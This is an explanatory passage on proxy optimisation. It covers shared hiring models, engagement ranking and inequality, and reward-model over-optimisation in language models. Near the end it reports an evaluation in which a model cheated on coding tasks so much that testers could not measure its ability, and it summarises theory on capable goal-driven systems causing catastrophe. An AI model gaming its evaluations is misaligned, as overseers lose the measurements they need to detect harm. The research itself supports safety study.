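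The models recommended 58% of applicants for an average position. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If every position had rejected 42% of applicants and the decisions had been independent, the figure would have been about 3%. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, so this headline figure is based on only about 21 people. The broader finding that rejections coincided more often than they would if decisions were independent is much more secure, because it held at every number of applications.

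For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues had sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American firms. Repeated rejection was as common there as it would be if employers' decisions were independent. Bommasani's team suggests that central screening may explain the difference. Another explanation is that Kline's team designed the fictional applicants to be equally appealing, apart from characteristics such as race and age, so employers had little difference in quality to agree about. Real applicants do differ in quality, and ten separate tests with a reliability of 0.5 would also reject many of them repeatedly. The hiring data contain no independent measure of quality, so they can't be used to distinguish justified agreement from shared error.

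The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But if people applied at random to positions connected to their earlier choices, they would need 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. Ten would be enough if decisions were independent.

Averages across employers also hid gaps between racial groups. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. These rates pass the American "four-fifths" guideline, which prompts scrutiny when a group's selection rate is significantly below that of the most selected group and less than 80% of it. But 10.6% of individual positions failed the guideline for Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications.

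Bommasani and colleagues did not observe employers' final decisions, so employers may still have accepted some applicants who were not recommended. The researchers believe employers very probably rejected these applicants, because the average position attracted 2,404 applications. Their results may also not apply to companies that screen applicants by résumé instead of with games.

### When a more accurate ranking leads to worse hires

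A shared model may be worth having if it is more accurate than the judgements it replaces. However, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that the quality of the people hired can fall even as the model's accuracy rises.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own evaluator, that evaluator may rank someone else first, and the firm then gets its first choice. Suppose that a first choice that differs from the competitor's is on average better than a second choice, and that a firm does better when its competitor ranks less accurately. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that there is then always some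 level of accuracy at which each firm is better off choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, but the two would together hire better people if both used human evaluators.

The loss can be small. In an example with three candidates and normal errors, it is about 4% of the total value of the hires. With three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect disappears under one standard model of ranking errors, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm improves hiring even when everyone uses it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that, in the kind of hiring market it models, monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

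Kim and colleagues found the same two effects in their simulations. When every firm used the same randomly chosen language model, the applicants whom humans rated highest were less likely to get jobs than when firms used a mixture of models. But firms did best when each used the latest model from a different company. Although these models' errors were more correlated than those of a random selection, their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

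### One job each

The ten-employer calculation counts offers, but a person can usually take only one full-time job. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that people who accept a job leave the pool, so firms that use the same ranking move down the list. If there are jobs for 90% of candidates, 10% go without whether firms use separate rankings or a shared one, though with a shared ranking it is the bottom 10% who miss out. A shared ranking could leave more people jobless if firms spent so long pursuing the same candidates that some vacancies stayed empty.

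Suppose the ten employers have three vacancies each and 100 people apply. Thirty people get jobs and 70 do not, whether the employers' rankings are identical or completely different. Sharing a score changes who those 70 are and whether the same people are rejected next year, so the effect on inequality appears mainly in lifetime earnings, as it did when a perfect test picked the same winners every year.

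In Kim and colleagues' simulations of 30 firms and 60 applicants, the people who found jobs got the best matches with their own preferences when all firms shared a single model, because the favoured applicants could choose among many firms. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely, so it can narrow the gap between people who have time to apply everywhere and people who do not. Someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one when firms ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely when firms shared a model.

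This reply is much weaker for loans. A lender that turns someone down doesn't need to fill a vacancy, and a loan to one borrower rarely prevents a loan to another. If every lender uses the same score and cut-off, people who score below the cut-off may go without credit.

### Adding a lottery

Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson propose a remedy in *Scarce resource allocations that rely on machine learning should be randomized* (2024). Institutions could keep a shared score but use chance to choose between people whom the score distinguishes poorly.

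For instance, each of the ten employers could accept everyone in the top 20% by score and give the next 40% a one-in-four chance. Each would still accept 30% of applicants on average. The table compares this with other arrangements. Mean ability is measured in standard deviations above the average applicant, and an applicant with several offers is counted once for each.

| Arrangement | No offers | Variance of offers | Mean ability of those accepted |
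|---|---|---|---|
| One shared test, reliability 0.5 | 70% | 21 | 0.82 |
| The same test with separate lotteries | 42% | 14.3 | 0.72 |
| Ten separate tests, reliability 0.5 each | 25% | 8.1 | 0.82 |
| All ten tests averaged into one shared score | 70% | 21 | 1.11 |

The lottery gives most of the middle group at least one offer, but reduces employers' advantage over random selection by about 12%. It works only if each employer draws separately, because a single shared draw would again give each person either ten offers or none. Ten separate tests spread the offers more widely without reducing accuracy, but someone has to pay for them and every applicant must sit all ten. Averaging those tests into one score costs the same and selects by far the most able people, but it returns the share with no offers to 70%.

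## Ranking by engagement and the distribution of attention

Many feeds and charts rank items by engagement, which means clicks, plays, likes or viewing time. Engagement is a proxy for how much people value an item, and its errors reinforce themselves because people can click only on what they see. Clicks raise an item's rank, so more people see it and click on it. If a platform shows everyone the same ranking, the top song can keep gaining listeners because, unlike a job applicant who has been hired, it stays available however many people have heard it.

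### Equal items, unequal shares

Suppose a platform has two equally good videos with one click each. Every new visitor clicks one of them with probability proportional to m^p, where m is the video's current number of clicks and p is the strength of the ranking rule. Mathematicians model this process as balls falling into bins.

The case p = 1 is the Pólya urn, which dates from 1923. The first video's final share of the clicks is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so half the time one of the two identical videos gets more than three-quarters of them. Early clicks matter most. Once a video leads by 60 clicks to 40, its final share will usually be between 50% and 70%.

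The table shows how the result depends on p. In the last column, one video is 10% more appealing, which multiplies the ratio of its chance to the other's by 1.1.

| Strength of the rule, p | Chance that a leader with 60 of 100 clicks gets the next one | Long run, equal videos | Long run, one video 10% more appealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Equal shares | It gets 10% more clicks |
| 0.5 | 55% | Equal shares | It gets 21% more clicks |
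| 0.9 | 59% | Equal shares, very slowly | It gets 2.6 times as many clicks |
| 1 | 60% | Unequal shares, set by early luck | It gets nearly all the clicks, very slowly |
| 2 | 69% | One video gets nearly all the clicks | One video gets nearly all the clicks, but not always the better one |

When p is above 1, one video eventually gets every new click, which *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) calls monopoly. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* finds that a clear leader takes a long time to emerge but then tends to stay ahead. If one of two videos has 52% of a very large number of clicks, its share will almost certainly never fall to 51%.

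With many equal videos and p = 1, the Gini coefficient of clicks approaches 0.5, and the luckiest tenth of the videos get a third of all clicks. Viewers lose nothing, because every video is equally good, but the creators' rewards are very unequal.

When the videos differ in appeal, ranking amplifies the differences. If p is below 1, clicks end up proportional to v^(1/(1−p)), where v is a video's appeal. When p is larger, ranking can also favour the less appealing video. With p = 2, the less appealing video in the table has a 48% chance of getting the first click. If it does, it leads by two clicks to one and has a 78% chance of getting the next.

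### The Music Lab

A real market has only one history, so researchers cannot test whether a hit would succeed again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a music website that could run several histories at once. In two experiments, 14,341 visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Each experiment randomly assigned visitors to an independent group or to one of eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people. The independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Visitors in each world also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

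In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports the Gini coefficients of downloads. It also adds a third experiment, with two social worlds and 2,930 generally older visitors.

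| Experiment | Gini, independent group | Gini, social worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Download counts, random order | 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| 2. Download counts, sorted by popularity | 0.19 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| 3. As in 2, older visitors | 0.27 | Similar to experiment 2 |

The inequality in the independent group reflects taste without the effect of popularity, but it also includes some chance. If the 48 songs had been equally appealing, chance alone would have produced a Gini of about 0.12, given the number of downloads in the second experiment. Sorting the songs greatly increased the effect of popularity. Visitors had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song in the first experiment and almost a 50% chance in the second.

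Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. It was higher in the social worlds than between random halves of the independent group. It was also about 50% higher in the second experiment than in the first, although that increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

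Knowing the audience's independent taste therefore gave only limited help in predicting success. It reduced the error by 16% in the second experiment and 38% in the third, compared with guessing that every song would get the same share. Visitors in the third experiment listened to about twice as many songs each, and Salganik and Watts suspect that this stopped appealing songs from going unnoticed.

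Averaging over many histories made the effect of listeners' taste visible again. A song's average rank across the eight worlds of the first experiment had a correlation of 0.93 with its average rank in the second. A real band gets only one history, so its bad luck is not averaged out.

### Separating the ranking rule from taste

The second Music Lab experiment changed both what visitors knew about popularity and where the popular songs appeared. *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation* describes an experiment that varied the order of news stories. Random order showed how much inequality in votes came from the stories' appeal. Ordering by popularity produced much more inequality, but so did a fixed order that ignored votes, so position alone can concentrate attention. The popularity ranking almost stopped changing after 50 people had made recommendations, so it also behaved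 like a fixed order.

*Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility of Content and Creators* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,000 users of a social network for 60 days. Users reacted to posts at random, which removed any effect of taste. Each feed held ten posts, and no post stayed eligible for more than 72 hours. Three of the rules below either filled at least 60% of the feed from a pool that included accounts the user followed or used following as one of several signals.

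| Ranking rule | Gini across posts | Posts shown at least once | Gini across creators | Creators shown at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 0.68 | 38% | 0.27 | 100% |
| Most reactions first | 0.99 | 2% | 0.73 | 51% |
| Posts liked by similar users | 0.19 | 99.7% | 0.24 | 100% |
| 60% followed accounts, newest first | 0.58 | 93% | 0.33 | 100% |
| 60% followed accounts, most reactions first | 0.84 | 75% | 0.72 | 100% |
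| Mixture of several signals | 0.46 | 98% | 0.42 | 100% |

No post was better than any other, so the differences between the rows come from the rules. Under the popularity rule, a post's reactions in its first ten hours correlated at 0.98 with its later exposure. When the popularity rule favoured followed accounts, it gave most of the extra exposure to creators who already had many connections.

The result for recommending posts liked by similar users is probably too favourable, because users in the study liked posts at random and so gave the system no lasting pattern of popularity to reproduce. Real users' likes are already concentrated on popular items, and Morini and colleagues warn that such systems can then reproduce that concentration.

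### Exposure on Twitter and X

In 2022, Lazovich and colleagues proposed using measures of income inequality, such as the Gini coefficient, to study how recommendation algorithms distribute exposure among people who post on Twitter. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* compared the posts that volunteers' friends published with the posts that Twitter showed the volunteers. The Gini coefficient across friends was 0.72 for published posts and 0.83 for posts shown. The most active tenth of friends wrote more than half the posts, and the tenth shown most often received over 70% of the exposure.

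Much of the inequality therefore existed before Twitter ranked anything, because some people post far more than others. The increase from 0.72 to 0.83 may overstate the effect of ranking. If 100 friends each publish one post and a user sees only ten of them, the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.9 even if the feed picks the ten at random. Comparing the ranked feed with a random or chronological feed of the same length would avoid this problem.

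*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) studied posts on X (formerly Twitter) from accounts that users did not follow during the 2024 American presidential election. The Gini coefficient of exposure averaged above 0.45 and was highest for right-leaning users. The paper interprets this as a sign that the algorithm amplifies certain accounts, but a Gini coefficient alone cannot separate amplification from differences in how much people post or how appealing their posts are.

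These figures may no longer describe the platform. Press reports cited in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) say that X began moving to a ranking system based on its Grok AI model in October 2025 and started ranking the feed of followed accounts the next month. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising on TikTok, lists low reproducibility and results that quickly go out of date among the limitations of audits of this kind.

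### Narrower listeners, wider attention

Personalised recommendations can weaken the popularity loop by giving people different rankings, but they may also narrow what each person hears. Suppose four listeners each play two podcast episodes. With a shared list of popular shows, everyone plays one episode of show A and one of show B. With personalised lists, each listener plays two episodes of a different favourite show.

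| Recommendations | Chance that two plays by one listener are of different shows | Chance that two plays by anyone are of different shows | Gini across the four shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Personalised | 0% | 75% | 0 |

The calculation allows the same play to be drawn twice. Total variety is the sum of the variety within listeners and the variety between them, just as total variance is the sum of the variance within groups and between them. Personalisation here removes all the variety within listeners but adds more between them.

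Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found this pattern in an experiment with 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, each user's home screen offered ten podcasts. The control group got the most popular ones among users of the same gender, age group and country, while the treatment group got recommendations that a neural network made mainly from their music history.

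Personalisation increased podcast streams by 29%. Among people who played at least one podcast, the diversity of categories per listener was 11.5% lower, while a measure of how much listeners differed from one another rose by 6%. The Gini coefficient across the 1,000 most popular podcasts fell from 0.692 to 0.642, so attention was more evenly spread among them.

Personalisation led many more people to try podcasts, so whether individual diversity fell depends on who is counted. Average diversity rose by 21% if people who played nothing count as having zero diversity. But Holtz and colleagues estimated that listening became narrower among people who would have played a podcast under either system.

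In an earlier field experiment, Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar found nearly the opposite. Introducing recommendations left individual diversity the same or higher and made overall sales more concentrated. Holtz and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because their own study measured categories rather than sales. That cannot fully explain the difference, because streams of individual podcasts also became less concentrated on Spotify. The choice of comparison group probably matters more. Spotify's control group already had a list of popular podcasts, so the experiment shows that personalisation concentrates attention less than a popularity list does, but it does not show how personalisation compares with having no recommendations.

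Short-video feeds can narrow quickly. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites research in which TikTok amplified content that matched a user's interests, often within 200 recommendations. It also cites an estimate that the median user watches about 90 videos a day, a rate at which 200 recommendations would take just over two days. As each feed narrows, attention could become more or less equally divided among creators, and evidence about one user's feed does not show which happens.

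### What creators earn

Platforms rarely publish creators' incomes, but Patreon, where fans pay creators a subscription, sells data on them. Patreon does little to help creators find an audience, so most bring fans from other platforms. In *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2025) used earnings from March of 2018, 2021 and 2024 to compare creators linked to a single platform.

They find that the upper tail of earnings roughly follows a power law, with a density exponent of about 2. This corresponds to a = 1 in the earlier formula for Pareto tails, so doubling an income level halves the number of creators above it. Among creators linked to YouTube, median earnings were $47 a month and the mean was $250.

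Earnings became more concentrated over time on most platforms. On Instagram, the density exponent fell from about 2.1 in 2021 to 1.84 in 2024. This implies that, in the upper tail, about 47% of creators earning more than any given amount earned more than twice that amount in 2021, compared with about 56% in 2024.

Strauss and colleagues consider recommendation algorithms a plausible cause but cannot separate their effect from that of changes in who uses Patreon or how willing audiences are to pay. Earnings can also be more concentrated than attention. If creators with larger audiences persuade a larger share of them to subscribe, so that earnings rise with attention to the power of 1.25, then an attention tail with a = 1.25 produces an earnings tail with a = 1. The most successful creators are also the most likely to hide their earnings, so the researchers had to estimate the missing figures.

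### Reserving exposure for newcomers

A platform can weaken the popularity loop by giving items some exposure that does not depend on past clicks, for example by testing every new item before ranking it. In the model with many equal videos and p = 1, the eventual Gini is 0.5 if ranking begins when each video has one click, but only 0.18 if the platform waits until each has ten.

Another way is to reserve a permanent share of exposure for videos chosen at random. With two equal videos and p = 1, reserving any share eventually equalises their clicks, but a small share works very slowly. If 10% of clicks come from random exposure, total clicks must grow about a thousandfold to halve the expected gap between the videos' shares of clicks, compared with fourfold if half come from random exposure. With p = 2, reserving 20% still leaves the leading video with 89% of the clicks, and equality returns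 only if the platform reserves at least half.

A quota can also give every creator some exposure without making exposure much more equal. In the simulation by Morini and colleagues, reserving 60% of each feed for followed accounts raised the share of creators who got any exposure under the popularity rule from 51% to 100%. The Gini coefficient across creators fell only from 0.73 to 0.72. This quota favours creators who already have followers, so one for newcomers might work differently. Strauss and colleagues suggest requiring platforms to use recommendation systems that give creators more reason to make niche content.

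Reserved exposure means that viewers spend some time on weak videos, but it also gives the platform a better measure of appeal. Suppose the share of viewers who would click on a video averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across videos. If the platform shows each new video to n randomly chosen people, the reliability of the observed click rate is n/(n + 99). Reliability is 0.09 after 10 showings and reaches 0.5 after 99. A platform that receives 10,000 new videos a day would need almost a million showings a day to reach a reliability of 0.5 for all of them.

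## Where the tail predictions fail for learned systems

Developers of language models cannot ask people to judge every answer, so they often rely on a reward model's scores. The theorems about extreme selection imply that pushing these scores very high keeps improving the answers if the scores' errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but eventually returns the answers to average quality if the errors are heavy-tailed. Researchers can test this directly by drawing hundreds of answers to one question and checking which are correct. The scores of two early reward models looked light-tailed, yet one of them later turned out to choose worse programs than a random pick would.

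### Training and using a reward model

A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score, r, and predicts that people will choose answer A over answer B with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Developers adjust the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. An answer that scores one point more than another should then win 73% of comparisons.

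Developers can push on this score through best-of-N selection or through reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. In reinforcement learning, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and so maximise

average reward − β × KL.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(new probability/old probability) over the trained model's answers. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives a certain answer 1% of the time, and that answer scores five points more than every other answer. The trained model gives it 2.7% of the time with β = 5 and 60% of the time with β = 1.

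Best-of-N also moves the answers away from the starting model, but slowly as N grows. If no scores tie, the KL divergence from the starting model is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.2 for N = 64.

In the classic experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed reward model in place of human judges, so that the target would be easy to measure. As they optimised a smaller proxy model's score, the target first rose and then fell. They called this over-optimisation, and the usual defence against it is a KL penalty.

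### What a KL penalty cannot rule out

Kwa and colleagues prove that this defence can fail. If the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any average reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some trained model reaches that reward while staying within the limit.

The proof makes answers with rewards above a high threshold t slightly more common. If the starting rewards follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and shape parameter a = 2, their mean is 2.

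| Answers made more common | Their frequency before | Their frequency after | Average reward after | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 22 | 0.08 |
| Reward above 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 22 | 0.00015 |

The two changes raise the average reward equally, but the second has a far smaller KL, which can shrink towards zero as t rises. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average could rise by at most 0.017 at a KL of 0.00015.

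If the target is light-tailed, a tiny KL also keeps its average near the starting value. The proxy can then rise without limit while the target barely moves. This result doesn't require the errors to be independent of the target, but it shows only that such models exist. Kwa and his co-authors think ordinary training with a penalty is more likely to let both reward and KL grow. They also prove that if target and error are light-tailed and independent, and the target has no upper limit, the average target grows without limit as β approaches zero.

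Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, created heavy tails by raising a small reward model's scores to the power of 6, 8 or 10, keeping the sign. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the resulting scores and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the target. Under a KL penalty, the stronger reward model's score rose and then collapsed, while the training reward generally kept rising. Under a Rényi penalty, which penalises answers more heavily when their probability grows by a large factor, the stronger reward model's score mostly rose and levelled off.

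Raising scores to a power in this way does not change their order. Best-of-N depends only on that order, so it would have picked exactly the same answers. The size of extreme scores does matter for reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how far best-of-N can raise the proxy. They consider rewards for which the chance of exceeding t falls at least as fast as e^(−(t/K)^θ), up to a constant factor, where K sets the scale. Normal tails have θ = 2, exponential tails have θ = 1, and heavier tails have θ below 1. The expected gain in reward then grows no faster than about (ln N)^(1/θ). With θ = 0.5, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 multiplies this bound by four. Pareto rewards are too heavy-tailed for the bound to apply. The bound limits only the proxy, so the chosen answers may still be bad even when it applies.

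### Two reward models that looked safe

Whether heavy tails are a practical danger depends on how real reward models behave. Kwa and colleagues tested two, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion. In one test, Starling scored 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normal. Results for Starling on 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) were ambiguous but consistent with light tails.

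Random samples seldom contain the most extreme cases, so another test used a search that altered strings step by step to raise Starling's score. The best string it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary replies. That string was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Best-of-N doesn't reach that KL divergence until N is about 1.7 million.

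Over-optimisation should not occur if errors are light-tailed and independent of the target, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton had observed it. Kwa and his co-authors think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because the features that earn an answer undeserved points may also make it worse. Alternatively, the reward models in the earlier experiments may have had heavier tails than the two they tested.

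### Value as an average over ranks

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, offer a way to study best-of-N without assuming independence. They replace each score with its rank, u, which runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring answers to 1 for the highest. Q(u) is the average target value of answers at rank u. The expected value of the answer that best-of-N selects is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

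This is a weighted average of Q, and the weights shift towards the top ranks as N grows. With 64 candidates, the winner has a 47% chance of coming from the top 1% of ranks.

Suppose a reward model works well almost everywhere. Below the top 1%, the share of correct answers at rank u equals u, so it is 30% at u = 0.3 and 90% at u = 0.9. In the top 1%, only 20% of answers are correct.

| Candidates, N | Chance that the selected answer is correct |
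|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 11 | 83% |
| 64 | 61% |
| 256 | 26% |

The defect makes best-of-256 worse than a random pick, but it lowers the overall share of correct answers by less than one percentage point, so a test that averages over all answers would hardly detect it.

Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) cannot change direction more often than Q does. If Q never falls, drawing more candidates never lowers V(N). A test with a limited number of candidates cannot guarantee this, because a defect in the top thousandth of ranks has little effect until N approaches 1,000.

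### Three classes of error

If the target is bounded and the errors are independent of it, the tail of the errors determines what happens to Q at the highest scores. Suppose half of all answers are correct and worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and the reward model adds a random error to each value. An incorrect answer needs an error of s to score s, while a correct one needs only s − 1. The share of correct answers at that score depends on how much rarer an error of s is than an error of s − 1.

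| Score | Correct, normal errors | Correct, Laplace errors | Correct, Student errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1. The Laplace errors have a density that falls exponentially on both sides of its centre, and the Student errors have three degrees of freedom and power-law tails. As N grows, best-of-N keeps improving under normal errors, levels off under Laplace errors and eventually returns to the average under Student errors.

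In the last case, selection gains the most at a particular number of candidates. For these Student errors that number is 11, and it is still 11 if the errors are three times as large. Larger errors mostly reduce the maximum gain.

A better proxy delays the decline but does not prevent it. In one simulation by Gui and her co-authors, the target had a standard deviation of 1 and the errors had very heavy tails. When the correlation between score and target rose from 0.5 to 0.95, the best N rose from 12 to 32, and the loss in target value between that point and N = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30. Even if only a tiny fraction of errors come from a heavy-tailed source, those errors eventually dominate the top scores.

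### Noise that varies with quality

Normally distributed errors can still do harm if they vary more for bad answers than for good ones. Suppose half of all answers are correct and scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for incorrect ones. A correct answer outscores an incorrect one 67% of the time. At a score of 2, 67% of answers are correct, but at 4 only 14% are, and at 6 fewer than one in a thousand are.

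Gui's team prove more generally that when errors are normal but their variance depends on quality, best-of-N converges on the one level of quality with the noisiest scores, even if that level is the worst. Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of quality only bring the outcome back to average.

In their simulations of this case, the score ranked the better answer higher in 83% of pairs. Even so, the average target value peaked at N = 32 and had fallen by 0.6 standard deviations by N = 512.

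### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

Gui and her co-authors then used a public data set to test 13 reward models on mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, following instructions and writing short programs. Each task had about 500 prompts, each with 32 answers that could be checked. For each of the 65 pairs of reward model and task, they compared the four highest-scoring answers to each prompt with all 32.

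In 59 pairs, the top four were correct at least as often as the average answer. The other six pairs were all in programming.

| Reward model, programming task | Correct program outscores incorrect one | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
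| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |

Starling is the larger model whose scores had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. It did badly here because it tended to score incorrect programs higher than correct ones, a problem that a histogram of its scores cannot show.

Most of these failures do not fit the heavy-tail explanation, in which selection helps at first and hurts later. In four of the six pairs, the best choice was not to select at all, and only Eurus had a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. A simpler explanation, based on the first column, may be that these models could barely tell good programs from bad ones at any score. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the failures about as well as the new tail measure did.

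The incorrect programs that scored highest were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs, and more often had valid syntax and a description of what the function does. Gui and her co-authors don't claim that these features caused the high scores. But if a reward model rewards them, its errors depend on the kind of answer it scores, and the assumption of independence fails.

The failures were not entirely confined to programming. When the researchers looked at the top two answers instead of the top four, one pair on the science task also failed. In a separate test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, four reward models showed no clear decline when given both question and answer. One of them, Tulu-3 8B, failed on the harder set of problems when given only the answer. Its accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was six points lower at N = 256. The failure disappeared when the researchers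 withheld the question but kept the usual conversation format, so missing information alone cannot explain it.

The data set and the language models that wrote the 32 answers date from 2024, so the results don't show how often current reward models fail or whether programming is still their weak point.

### Searching and retraining

Best-of-N can select only from answers that the starting model produces. Suppose a flaw in the reward model gives one kind of answer 20 extra points, and the starting model produces it once in a billion attempts. Best-of-64 would sample it for about one prompt in 16 million. The ideal solution to KL-penalised training with β = 1 would give that answer about a third of the time. Real training would have to sample the answer before it could reinforce it, but each success would then make it more common. A reward model can therefore pass every test on random samples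 and still fail in training.

The theorems also assume that the proxy stays fixed as optimisation pressure rises. But when a trained model starts producing strange answers, developers can collect new human comparisons and use them to correct the reward model. This may stop a decline that the theorems predict, if people notice the problem.

Changing the language model can also affect how well the same reward model works. On the programming task, the four answers Eurus scored highest were correct 13 points more often than average when a Llama model had written them, and 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku had. The other five failing reward models also helped with some language models and hurt with others. A number of candidates that is safe for one system may therefore be unsafe after the language model is upgraded.

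### Capacity and double descent

Sohl-Dickstein's essay explains over-optimisation by comparing a model's capacity with the complexity of its task. A weak model makes too little progress on the proxy to do much damage, and a very flexible one can satisfy the proxy without extreme behaviour elsewhere. The danger is greatest in between, when a model has just enough capacity to do well on the proxy, but only by behaving in extreme ways everywhere else.

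An example from ordinary prediction can be worked out exactly. Suppose 200 independent, normally distributed characteristics affect an outcome equally and together contribute a variance of 1, while noise adds a variance of 0.04. A developer fits a linear model to 100 training examples, using some of the characteristics. If many sets of weights fit perfectly, she chooses the smallest weights. The proxy is a low average squared error on the training examples, and the target is a low error on new cases.

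| Characteristics in the model | Training error | Error on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 98 | 0.01 | 54 |
| 110 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 150 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.58 |

With 98 characteristics, the model can fit the examples closely only by using huge weights, which produce wild predictions for new people. With 200, many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, including one with modest weights. Machine-learning researchers call this pattern double descent, because in many problems the error on new cases falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as models grow. This example shows only the second fall.

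The last three models all have a perfect proxy score, but their error on new cases differs tenfold. Predictions based only on the strength of selection and the tail of the errors miss this difference, because they leave out how the system reaches a high score.

The capacity argument is a reason for optimism about errors from a small sample, but not about a reward that is wrong for everyone. If a reward model generally gives higher scores to polished but faulty programs, a more capable language model will be better at writing them.

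### When cheating breaks the measurement

In a recent evaluation, a capable system exploited the way people scored it. The organisation METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software set-up.

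Research & Development World reports how much the result depended on the treatment of those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Excluded | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Success | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of the estimates robust. Excluding the attempts is not neutral, because it removes most of the evidence on several long tasks.

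In the simple model P = V + E, the error is a random amount added to the score. Here the system produces much of the error by exploiting loopholes, and the error is hard to separate from ability on the tasks that matter most to the estimate. More test runs would average out random noise, but they would not determine which attempts deserve credit. The evaluation shows that strong optimisation can damage the measurements people would need to notice harm, though it doesn't show that cheating harmed any user.

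### Outcomes worse than no optimisation

When errors are heavy-tailed and independent, strong optimisation of the proxy returns the target to its starting value. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes, and describe conditions under which a sufficiently capable system does much worse than that. They compare a system that acts at random with a highly capable one that pursues an arbitrary goal. The random system usually achieves nothing, like a robot that falls over and lies still, while the capable one may rearrange the world to suit its goal, with disastrous results for everyone else.

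Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about human preferences that the reward must contain if a fully capable system is to stay above a chosen safety level:

information ≥ (1/a) × D.

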